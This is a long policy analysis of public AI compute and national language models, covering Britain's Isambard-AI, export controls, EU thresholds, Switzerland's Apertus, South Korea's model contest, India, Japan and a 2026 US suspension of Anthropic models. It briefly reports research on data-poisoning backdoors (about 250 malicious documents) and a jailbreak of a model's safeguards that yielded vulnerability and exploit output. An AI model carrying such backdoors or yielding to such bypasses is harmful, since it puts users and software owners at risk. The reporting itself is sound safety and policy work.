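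The public funder UK Research and Innovation sets out the terms for large projects in *AI open access call* (2026). The call that closed in July offered up to 8 million chip-hours, about a sixth of the machine's annual total. Applicants review one another's proposals, and anyone who fails to deliver the reviews loses their own chance of getting time. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and allocate time to the top tier first. If there isn't enough time for all the good proposals, they can use a partial lottery to choose among them.

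Companies also have to spend their own money, because free computing time counts as a subsidy. For industrial research, the computing time can cover at most 70 per cent of a small company's project costs, so a company that receives time worth £700,000 must put in at least £300,000. For work closer to a finished product, the limit for a medium-sized company is 35 per cent, so it must put in £650,000 to receive £350,000 of computing time.

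The largest permitted project would get about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. That is enough for serious research, such as training a model with 20 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, but training Grok 4 took about 250 times as much compute. Five projects of the maximum size would use nearly all the compute in the call. The state can make exceptions for companies it invests in, and has given Prima Mente, a start-up working on dementia, a million chip-hours through its Sovereign AI Fund.

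### How full the machine is and what came out

"Utilisation" has two meanings. The 40 per cent in the training calculation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a program achieves while it is running. The other meaning is the share of available chip-hours that people use, which a public funder also needs to know. If users occupy 80 per cent of the hours and their programs achieve 40 per cent of peak speed, the machine delivers 32 per cent of its theoretical maximum.

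Whether public ownership saves money depends partly on how many of the machine's available hours are used. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the cost of Isambard-AI at over £300 million, including power and staff. That is about £1.26 for every available chip-hour over five years, or $1.63 at $1.30 to the pound. Over six years it is $1.36. Epoch AI used rental prices of around $2 an hour in its Grok 4 estimate. At that price, Britain would break even if users filled about 82 per cent of the hours over five years, or 68 per cent over six. If rents fell, users would have to fill more of the hours for Britain to break even. The comparison also leaves out the value of keeping medical records on a machine that the public controls.

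University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* gives no such percentage, but notes that every call for access has been oversubscribed. This shows that people want more time than the scheme offers, as expected when access is free. It doesn't show how much time they use, since a team can win 100,000 hours and then use half of them. The operators may also keep some chips free on purpose. Slides from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing programme, advise giving AI researchers fast access even if this lowers total utilisation. Someone testing an idea in an interactive session can't wait until tomorrow for each result, so a machine at 95 per cent utilisation might serve researchers worse than one at 80 per cent. The government could show how much of the capacity is used by publishing the hours offered, allocated and used each month.

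The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* counts about 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in the first year, and describes ten of the projects. One team is learning to recognise illness in dairy cows from video, and another is training language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages. Four of the ten have published their chip-hours, which total roughly 1.7 million, less than 4 per cent of a year's capacity. Large allocations don't guarantee better science, and a Manchester team used just 384 processor-hours (two days on eight processors) to refine a model of air pollution across Britain from a resolution of 50 kilometres to 2–3 kilometres.

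The university built the machine and chose these success stories, so they are not a representative sample of the projects that used it. One story describes Prima Mente's newer model as having 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training it would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over thirty times what a million chip-hours provide at 40 per cent utilisation. The model might use only a small part of its parameters for each token, or the 80 trillion tokens might be the data available rather than the amount the team trained on.

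Two of the ten projects had links to frontier developers. In one, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in models of widely different sizes. Researchers had expected larger models to need proportionally more. In the other, Geodesic Research trained models on stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, and found that the models tended to copy the behaviour in the stories. According to the university, OpenAI has since used Geodesic's data in its experiments.

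Governments can influence frontier AI this way without a frontier-sized machine. Researchers publish a result about training, and a developer that finds it useful applies it to much larger models. As with a benchmark, the developer decides whether to do so, and it will more readily adopt a cheap safety measure than one that makes its product worse. Academics could also have rented the chips for these two studies. Public compute made the work easier to fund, and probably quicker, but the published accounts don't show that it was necessary.

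### Supplying compute and controlling it

A government supplies compute when it pays for computing time, and controls compute if it can also decide who uses the machine, inspect how they use it and keep it running when others object. India's subsidies supply a lot of compute but don't give the state ownership of it. Canada's support for Cohere depends on an American operator, though the data centre is in Ontario and subject to Canadian courts.

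Britain has more control over Isambard-AI. The access rules include a right to pause users' work for urgent national needs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer about copyright, Lloyd of Effra (2026) explains that every user must sign an agreement requiring lawful use. A company that broke it could lose its computing time. This gives ministers authority over 4,000 users in Britain, but none over OpenAI, which has its own chips.

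Control over the supply of new chips is much rarer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators became interested in it. Frontier training needs large data centres, which are hard to hide because of their power use and equipment. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. A seller can refuse to deliver chips, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or a set of weights at almost no cost. Very few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them.

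Since October 2023, one of the main limits in American export rules for chips has been a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip like those in Isambard-AI does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores around 16,000, so an exporter needs a licence to sell it to China, which Washington can refuse. In December 2025, Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the revenue.

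The United States has this power because American firms design most advanced AI chips, and because its rules can also cover foreign products made with American technology. The Netherlands could block the most advanced machines for printing circuits, since only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Taiwan manufactures the chips, South Korea makes much of the fast memory they need, and Japan supplies specialised equipment and chemicals. None of these four could easily defy Washington, but each could disrupt production. Britain has some influence too, but less. Arm, based in Cambridge, designed the ordinary processor cores in Isambard-AI's chips, and in 2022 it reportedly held back its fastest designs from the Chinese company Alibaba because it did not expect to get British and American licences.

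Export controls don't block all access to chips. Smugglers can move chips through third countries, and a company may rent time abroad on chips that it couldn't import. Developers have also learned to do more with less computing power, and China's Moonshot AI produced Kimi K3 after nearly four years of restrictions. Controls on new sales don't stop a country from using the machines it already has. If the United States stopped supplying Britain, Isambard-AI would keep running until it ran short of spare parts and software updates.

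### A threshold that a public machine can cross

Governments can also use compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The threshold is easy to apply as a first filter because a developer usually knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas benchmarks require a model to test.

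Isambard-AI, a university supercomputer, would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 53 days of uninterrupted training. When EU lawmakers agreed on that threshold in December 2023, it covered a handful of the most advanced models. By 2025, Grok 4 had used about fifty times that amount of compute.

Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The Commission can change the threshold, and will probably have to if it wants to keep covering only frontier models.

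Outsiders can't reliably check how much compute a developer used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range, and it inferred some other models' totals from their benchmark scores. A regulator therefore depends on the developer's records. The threshold also counts only training compute, so it misses what a model gains from extra compute while it is being used.

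### Is a small public machine worth having?

Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in public compute. In August 2025 it told investors to expect more than $20 billion that financial year from sovereign AI, meaning sales for national AI projects. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) reports the company's argument that locally run models can be subject to local law alone. That is overstated, because American export law governs the chips. Nvidia also cites a French ministry that saved €2 million for 10,000 employees, but this is a modest €200 each, and the figure comes from the seller.

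Isambard-AI's director values its Nvidia chips at around £25,000 each, or about £136 million in total. That is more than half of the £225 million that the university gives as the machine's cost. In response, Britain is to spend £150 million on new types of chip for running models, favouring designs from British firms and start-ups. This could reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia after 2030. But a new chip needs software that researchers are willing to use, and it would probably still be made in Taiwan.

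Chips also age quickly. Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the world in November 2025 and, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Node to Node*, 13th by its first anniversary. It fell much further relative to the frontier developers' machines. A government that wants to keep up with those developers has to replace its machine every few years. One that wants to train software for doctors or study model safety can use the same chips for longer, which suits a budget that Parliament approves only once.

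Power can limit a project before money does. The university first proposed 3,000 chips. The government asked for the largest machine that the site's 5 megawatts could support, and the suppliers fitted 5,448 chips within that limit. Twenty machines like it would need about 100 megawatts, though newer chips do more work for the same electricity. OpenAI was using about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. In its October 2026 budget, Britain offered priority grid connections to data centres that invest in local communities and protect water supplies, as CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres* reports. A private data centre that accepts the offer adds capacity in Britain, but its owner decides who uses that capacity.

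Skilled people are harder for governments to get than chips. About 35 people run the Bristol centre, and they had the system working within two years of the funding decision, compared with the usual three to five for projects of this size. Supporters argue that public compute keeps researchers and founders from moving abroad. It probably helps, because a doctoral student who can't get chips has good reason to join a company that has them. But the company can also offer a much higher salary. Nobody has published figures on how many people stayed because of Isambard-AI.

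The case for a small machine is stronger when a country uses it to run models rather than train them. A health ministry could test an open-weight model on a secret medical exam without sending the questions through a developer's servers. Isambard-AI has enough chips to run about 85 copies of Kimi K3 if each needs only the recommended minimum of 64. The Bristol centre is preparing a service that would let many users send requests to models on the machine. In an emergency, officials could use their right to pause other work and give the service every chip, but this would stop hundreds of research projects. Whether the results would be good enough for hospitals and tax offices depends on which models are available.

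## National models: cost, quality and use

A country that only runs models developed by others is limited to the abilities those developers chose to include. A national model is meant to change that. Governments can get one in three main ways, which differ widely in cost and in how much control they provide.

### Three routes and what a country controls

A team that trains a model from scratch, starting with random weights, chooses the training text, the mix of languages and the rules about what to leave out, so it knows what went into the model. But it usually still depends on American chips.

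It is cheaper to take an open-weight model and train it further on local text. AI Singapore makes its SEA-LION models this way, and the Indian company Sarvam did the same in May 2025 with a model from Mistral. A team that does this can keep and run its copy for as long as it likes. But it usually can't inspect the original training data, so it can't rule out a hidden weakness, and it has no guarantee that the original developer will publish a better model next year.

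The third route is for the state to give a private company money, chips or contracts. The company normally owns the weights and decides what to charge for the model and when to update it, unless the government negotiates something else. The company may also change owners. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known developer of language models, now belongs to the Canadian company Cohere.

These routes overlap, since India and South Korea both support companies that train models from scratch. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* calls a model fully indigenous if an Indian organisation trained it from scratch, on computers in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data. Sarvam's newer models qualify even though they were trained on Nvidia chips. Varya, a video generator that an Indian company derived from an Alibaba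 model, is in the lowest of the study's three tiers.

Control of a national model can also weaken after launch. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, training on user feedback and links to outside services can gradually restore foreign dependence. A government therefore needs people who can retrain and check the model for as long as anyone uses it.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and its national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English. They published the weights, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the data, so outsiders can check nearly everything.

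The team was unusually strict about data. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated collectors should leave alone. The team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to older collections too, removing text from sites that had objected only after it was collected.

It also tried to stop the model from reciting its sources. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token in a passage. The Swiss team skipped some of these tokens, using a fixed rule based on the 50 tokens before each one, so the same passage has the same gaps each time and the model never learns it word for word. To test this, the team planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. The model generally recited these no better than books it had never seen. The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 extracts, all from famous works such as the Bible and Keats's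 poems. The web has many slightly different copies of these works, and the gaps fell in different places in each copy.

Three figures for the computing time are in circulation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run of the larger model at around 6 million chip-hours. Their measured speed of 723 tokens a second per chip gives nearly the same answer:

15 × 10¹² / (723 × 3,600) ≈ 5.8 million

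The 6 million hours exclude crashes, restarts and an inefficient early period. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also estimate that the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million hours. Christoph writes that the model took more than 10 million hours, but according to EPFL's *Apertus* that figure also covers research into other foundation models.

| What the hours cover | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
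|---|---|---|
| Main run of the 70-billion-parameter model | 6 million | $12 million |
| The same run with normal overheads | 8.8 million | $18 million |
| Apertus and related research | Over 10 million | Over $20 million |

The technical report lists about 100 contributors. If their work added up to 35 full-time years at $150,000 each, staff would add about $5 million. A reasonable estimate for the whole project is therefore $17–25 million. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on capital investment about every 15 minutes.

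For this money Switzerland got a model well behind its rivals. The larger Apertus scored 30.6 per cent on GPQA, a test of hard science questions on which guessing would score about 25. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size that Meta released in December 2024, scored 59.6. The strict data rules may explain part of the gap, but OLMo 2, an American model with less than half the parameters and equally open data, also beat Apertus on most of the general tests that the Swiss team had held back until the end. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the model was about two years behind the best American ones when it came out (*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

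Version 1.5 of Apertus, released in July 2026, can handle images and audio. Swissinfo reports that version 2.0 is planned for 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, that Apertus does not aim to compete with private frontier models. Christoph suggests that in that case a government should fund such a model as research or standards-setting and not call it sovereignty, because Switzerland has nothing to bargain with once it has given the model away.

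### South Korea's contest

South Korea set a much higher goal. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a domestic model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading frontier models. Press reports that year put the state's commitment at about 530 billion won ($390 million). In August the science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The Asia Business Daily reported that the teams would receive chips, data and help with recruiting, and that the ministry planned to drop one team every six months.

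Each round had 100 points: 40 for benchmarks, 35 for an expert panel and 25 for users' opinions. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams instead of one. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver passed the benchmarks, but The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry excluded it for building on overseas models, although the rules required training from scratch.

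The disputed part of Naver's model was an image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers that a language model can use. The encoder came from Alibaba's Qwen models, and Naver argued that it was a standard component the company could replace. A rival's chief executive also accused Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one. Upstage showed its training records publicly, and the executive apologised.

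Excluding Naver for using Alibaba's encoder was reasonable if the government wanted to build skills and improve security, though it removed one of the country's most experienced developers from the contest. Naver couldn't fully inspect how Alibaba had trained the encoder, and Korean engineers learned less by borrowing a part than they would have by making one. Using the encoder did not threaten access, however, because Naver had its own copy, which Alibaba couldn't have switched off. The ministry offered a way back in, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that none of the eliminated companies wanted it. A start-up called Motif Technologies took the place.

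Motif then had the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index from any country except the United States and China, and the ministry eliminated it in August. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) gives figures that help to explain this:

| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
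| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The user evaluation carried the fewest points, but the teams' scores differed most on it. A team that led by 4 points on benchmarks but came last with users, trailing by 5, would have been behind. The ministry did not publish each team's scores, but Han and Kim (2026) obtained detailed results in which Motif was competitive on benchmarks and with experts. A vice minister said it had done less well on usability. Weaker usability is a fair reason to drop a model meant for offices and schools, but an odd one in a contest whose stated goal was to match the frontier.

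The remaining teams have improved quickly. LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, from November 2026, scored about as well as two leading Chinese open-weight models on a test of office automation, according to the company's own results in The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). It is still some way from the 95 per cent target. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, it scored 78.0, about 85 per cent of the 91.2 that Kimi K3 had reached by August. On SWE-bench Pro it scored 59.2, or 74 per cent of the best published score from July. Both percentages are rough, because developers may have run the tests with different software and many SWE-bench Pro tasks are faulty.

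Chips are one reason for the gap. The ministry planned to provide about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026. Even if each team had that many to itself, six months of uninterrupted training at 40 per cent utilisation would give about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a thirty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

By the autumn, the government had doubts about its own plan. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the evaluation system was lagging behind global standards (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, which companies will have to match. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and 800 billion won is for training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).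 The chip budget works out at about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably pays for much of the data centre too. If each chip did the work of ten H100s, the 10,000 chips would equal about 6 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The original contest will continue with more emphasis on industrial uses. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects the ministry to choose two finalists in February 2027, a month before the frontier project begins. Companies that have spent more than a year competing in the contest still don't know how it will connect to the frontier project.

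### India, Japan and Britain

India supported twelve organisations instead of running a knockout contest. Of these, Sarvam has published the most about its results. Its larger model has 106 billion parameters but uses 10.3 billion for each token, so it needs about a seventh as much compute per token as the larger Apertus. Sarvam trained it on subsidised chips in an Indian data centre. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, made Param2, a smaller model with about 17 billion parameters. According to Indian press reports in late 2025, Sarvam's subsidy was about ₹99 crore ($11 million) and BharatGen's award was about ₹989 crore ($110 million).

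Sarvam's results depend heavily on the age of the test. It scored 90.6 per cent on MMLU, a saturated test that frontier developers have mostly stopped reporting. On newer tests it was far behind:

| Test | Sarvam-105B | Best frontier model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 94.1 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 | 64.7 |

These are the developers' own scores. Inkling, an open-weight model that uses about four times as many parameters per token, also beat Sarvam on all three. Ten of the twelve organisations had no public results on the study's benchmarks by August 2026. Some may have good unreleased models, but Indian taxpayers can't tell. The government could fix this cheaply by making published test results a condition of its grants.

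Japan is trying something larger with Noetra, a new company whose president, Hironobu Tamba, also led SoftBank's language-model subsidiary. Noetra appears to be the company carrying out a national programme backed by SoftBank, Sony and Honda. Japanese press reports in December 2025 described about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) of state aid over five years and a target of one trillion parameters. The aid would be roughly 300 times the estimated cost of Apertus. The programme would also give Japan a developer whose backers include big industrial customers, which neither Apertus nor BharatGen had. Noetra is too new to judge whether that works.

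Britain considered a national model and decided against one. In early 2023, some business leaders and researchers urged the government to fund a "BritGPT". The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and a former member recalls in *Against Comparative Advantage* that the team thought BritGPT would be a poor use of taxpayers' money. The taskforce later became AISI, so Britain put the money into testing companies' models instead. AISI has since had a documented effect on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. Judging by Apertus, £100 million would have been enough to train a national model but not to keep one at the frontier.

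The same former official now thinks the case for national models is stronger. The essay cites South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country to concentrate on machinery instead, because it lacked iron ore, skilled workers and a large home market. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean steelmaker POSCO the most efficient in the world. A country can therefore create an advantage, and experts who look only at present costs may miss this.

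But a steel mill can earn money for decades, while a model may be out of date in a year. POSCO could also catch up because its competitor's methods were changing slowly. The essay accepts much of this, and proposes only that national developers improve on the best open-weight models in case access to American models becomes severely limited.

### Are frontier models already better at the home language?

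Published evidence on how frontier and national models compare in French, Hindi and Korean is more limited than either critics or supporters of national models imply, and the people who built the tests often had a model to promote. Critics often say that frontier models are already better in these languages than the local alternatives. If so, a ministry that only wants good Hindi should buy a foreign model.

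The Swiss figures are the most useful, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran Apertus and its rivals on the same tests.

| Test | Who built it | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about Switzerland, in five languages | The Apertus team | 67.2 | 74.3 |
| Exam questions in 44 languages | Researchers including an Apertus team member | 58.2 | 71.9 |
| Translation from one form of Romansh into German | Researchers led by an Apertus contributor | 44.7 | 35.6 |

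The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the third shows BLEU, the translation score that NIST used in the 2000s. An American model scored higher than the Swiss one on a test of knowledge about Switzerland that the Swiss team wrote. Google's Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, also scored higher. Current frontier models are much better than either, so they would very probably beat the original Apertus too.

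Romansh has only tens of thousands of speakers, so developers have little commercial reason to collect text in it. The Swiss team behind Apertus did collect some, and Apertus translated Romansh better than Llama in every comparison. But Llama is not a frontier model, and a newer model might have caught up. The test shows that a model trained with deliberate attention to a small language can translate it better than a stronger general model of the same size, at least for a while.

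There is no good published comparison of models for Hindi. Sarvam reports results on a test it calls IndiVibe, and BharatGen mostly on other tests, so we can't rank the two Indian developers. OpenAI's IndQA would give any other company's model an unfair advantage over OpenAI's, because OpenAI kept the questions that its own models answered badly.

How well the models handle Korean is almost as uncertain. The ministry praised SK Telecom's model for its Korean without publishing a comparison with GPT or Claude. Kim Hyun-woo, who leads a joint laboratory of Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST, says existing Korean datasets often rely on translated text, according to UA.News' *Nvidia та KAIST планують оприлюднити 1 млн корейськомовних зразків для ШІ*. A test of translated American questions would favour a model that had learned mainly from English. The Swiss scores for Apertus are averages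 over several languages, so they don't show how well it handles French alone.

The critics are probably right that frontier models have better general knowledge and reasoning in widely spoken languages, because the gap on other tests is so wide. They haven't shown that frontier models are better at regional dialects, legal forms or the way officials write. The Indian government could settle much of this for Hindi by running Sarvam, BharatGen and three frontier models on one secret test. The runs would cost $2,500, assuming $500 per model as in the earlier Thai budget, and writing the questions would cost extra.

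### Who uses national models

Apertus has passed four million downloads, though a program that downloads the model every day is counted each time. Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the project's user community, told Swissinfo that he knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 models that others have derived from it. There may be more users he doesn't know about, since no one needs permission to use the model.

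The clearest public-sector user of Apertus is the canton of Ticino, where officials have to translate between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton is introducing a translation system on its own premises so that private documents stay under its control. Its migration office benefits most. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

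These are good uses, but both organisations could have kept their documents just as private by running another open-weight model on the same machines. Artificialy, which works with clients on this kind of task, says it often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's languages. Bajour values knowing what went into the model. Those are real advantages, though neither organisation has published a blind comparison.

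Other potential users have held back. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, hasn't used Apertus for clients, but has tried it in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 better at following instructions and flagging questions it couldn't answer, but still weak at keeping every part of an answer faithful to its sources. Liip also found that the model didn't cause all the mistakes. In one case, the search program had supplied an old document about Zurich's population.

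Even a free model costs money to run. Public AI, a non-profit service, set aside more than 115,000 chip-hours in at least five countries so that people could try Apertus online (*With love, from Switzerland*, 2025). That is only enough to run about 13 chips for a year. A government that wanted millions of citizens to use its model would need a much larger budget for running it than for training it.

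In South Korea, companies with existing customers can find users more easily. SK Telecom (2025) says it can offer its model through services with 20 million users, and Upstage plans to offer its own through the internet portal Daum. This reach doesn't show that anyone prefers the national model. In India, Sarvam's 2025 adaptation of a Mistral model drew some mockery after only a few hundred downloads in its first two days. Early downloads are a poor guide to eventual use, because companies may later use the model through a paid service, but neither Sarvam nor BharatGen has published clear figures on how many people use their newer models.

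### Whether frontier developers have reacted

There is no documented case of a middle power's national model causing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to change a price, publish weights or alter its training. Such an effect would be hard to document even if it existed, because companies rarely explain these decisions and a small competitor would be only one of many influences.

The nearest precedent for influencing price and openness is DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. After it released a cheap, open reasoning model in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and OpenAI published two open-weight models that August. DeepSeek had this effect because its model was almost as good as OpenAI's and cost much less. LG now gives developers free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, but this gives companies little new reason to demand a discount from OpenAI,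 because they can already download Chinese models of similar quality.

Apertus could influence data practices more than prices. Developers sometimes argue that they can't build useful models without training on text whose owners object. Hernández-Cano and colleagues showed that a team can respect those objections, even retroactively, and still produce a model that a canton wants to use. They also published the tools. But Apertus is so far behind frontier models that their developers can reply that the restrictions would ruin their products. A court or regulator might find the Swiss example more persuasive than a competitor would.

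Publishing training data in a language may improve how well other companies' models handle it. Nvidia and KAIST plan to publish at least a million samples of Korean training data in 2027, under a five-year partnership worth $300 million, most of it in computing time. The laboratory doesn't intend to build another model. If the samples are good, OpenAI and Google can train on them for free, which may improve their models' Korean more than competition from a Korean model would. Governments could fund similar data for Thai or Hindi. A country might keep such data private to give its own companies an advantage, but it would then lose this influence over foreign models.

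National models have influenced each other. AI Singapore based a version of SEA-LION on the Swiss model Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what the original training data contained. Since the Swiss team had already paid for the expensive first stage of training, Singapore could spend its money on Southeast Asian languages.

### What a country gets for the money

Cost alone is a weak objection to a model like Apertus. It cost $20 million, which is similar to what universities spend on other research equipment and less than a tenth of the cost of the Isambard-AI machine. Japan's ¥1 trillion and South Korea's 4.7 trillion won need a much stronger justification, because only a model close to the frontier would earn that money back.

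Ageing is a bigger problem. A country that trained a new model of Apertus's size every two years for $20 million, and kept 35 people on the project at $150,000 each a year, would spend about $15 million a year. Its model would probably stay about as far behind the frontier as it was at the start. If the country let training compute grow fivefold a year, the pace Epoch AI has found at the frontier, the next run would need 25 times as much compute. Better chips and methods would reduce the cost, but not by enough for a university to afford it.

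Opponents also think that governments build models for prestige when officials have more urgent needs. Lee Jun-seok, an opposition member of South Korea's parliament, said in The Korea Times' *Korea needs AI-ready ontology, should not end with developing models* (2026) that ministries without a plan tend to ask for more chips. His office organised records of 2.8 million government purchases so that an AI program could analyse them, and found signs of misuse involving 562.8 billion won, slightly more than the reported budget of the model contest. The suspected misuse still needs investigation. His office needed useful software as well as organised records to find it, but the software apparently didn't have to be a national model.

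At the same discussion, the security expert Lim Jong-in argued that South Korea should keep domestic models for defence and cybersecurity. He noted that Samsung uses its own model partly to prevent chip designs from leaking through an outside service. Running a foreign open-weight model inside Samsung would also prevent that leak. A domestic model mainly adds protection against anything the original developer hid in the weights, which testers still can't reliably detect. This danger is remote for a ministry that translates residence permits, but an army may reasonably pay to avoid it.

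The skills that engineers gain from training a national model are harder to put a price on. The Swiss engineers had to trace slowdowns to a fault in Nvidia's software, fix crashes in the operating system and learn to restart a run on thousands of chips after a failure. By the end, 4,096 chips working together were about 80 per cent as efficient as a small group. Few people outside the big developers have this experience, and it helps a country judge those developers' claims, though the country may later lose some of its engineers to jobs in California. Further training of an existing model is cheaper but teaches engineers less about this work, because it usually runs on far fewer chips.

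Open training data is also useful for benchmarking. Researchers can search Apertus's training data for a test's questions and answers, whereas outsiders can only guess whether GPT-5.6 was trained on them. A ministry could use a model like Apertus as a control in its own tests. It would check that the questions don't appear in the model's training data, then change the questions and compare how much each model's score drops. Switzerland has already paid for Apertus, and other countries can use it for free.

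## Loss of access to foreign models and the value of a fallback

A national model that trails the frontier may still be worth having if better foreign models become unavailable. In June 2026, users lost access to two of the best overnight, and most waited 19 days to regain access to the one that had been public.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

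At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

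The letter was the kind that tells a single company it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies, and a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Treating online access to a model as an export was new. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

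Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. In its own tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. But the company complied within hours and spent the next two weeks negotiating.

On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic kept talking to the government about access for its foreign partners.

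Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

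### What the suspension shows about dependence

Customers lost access to Fable 5 even though Anthropic wanted to keep selling it, had a strong commercial reason to do so and said publicly that the order was wrong. A hospital in Lyon with an excellent contract could still have lost the model that evening. The order came without notice, in an unpublished letter, so foreign governments had no chance to object beforehand.

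The case is weaker evidence that Washington would cut off allies to pressure them, because Americans lost access too and the stated concern was security. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks the administration did not seriously consider the effect on allies. That may not reassure allies much, since a country can't negotiate an end to a dispute that doesn't involve it.

Americans lost access, however, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. With nationality checks, only non-Americans would have lost the models. Developers now have a reason to build such checks, which would spare their American customers next time but make a ban on foreign users easier to impose. The partial return of Mythos 5 already favoured American organisations.

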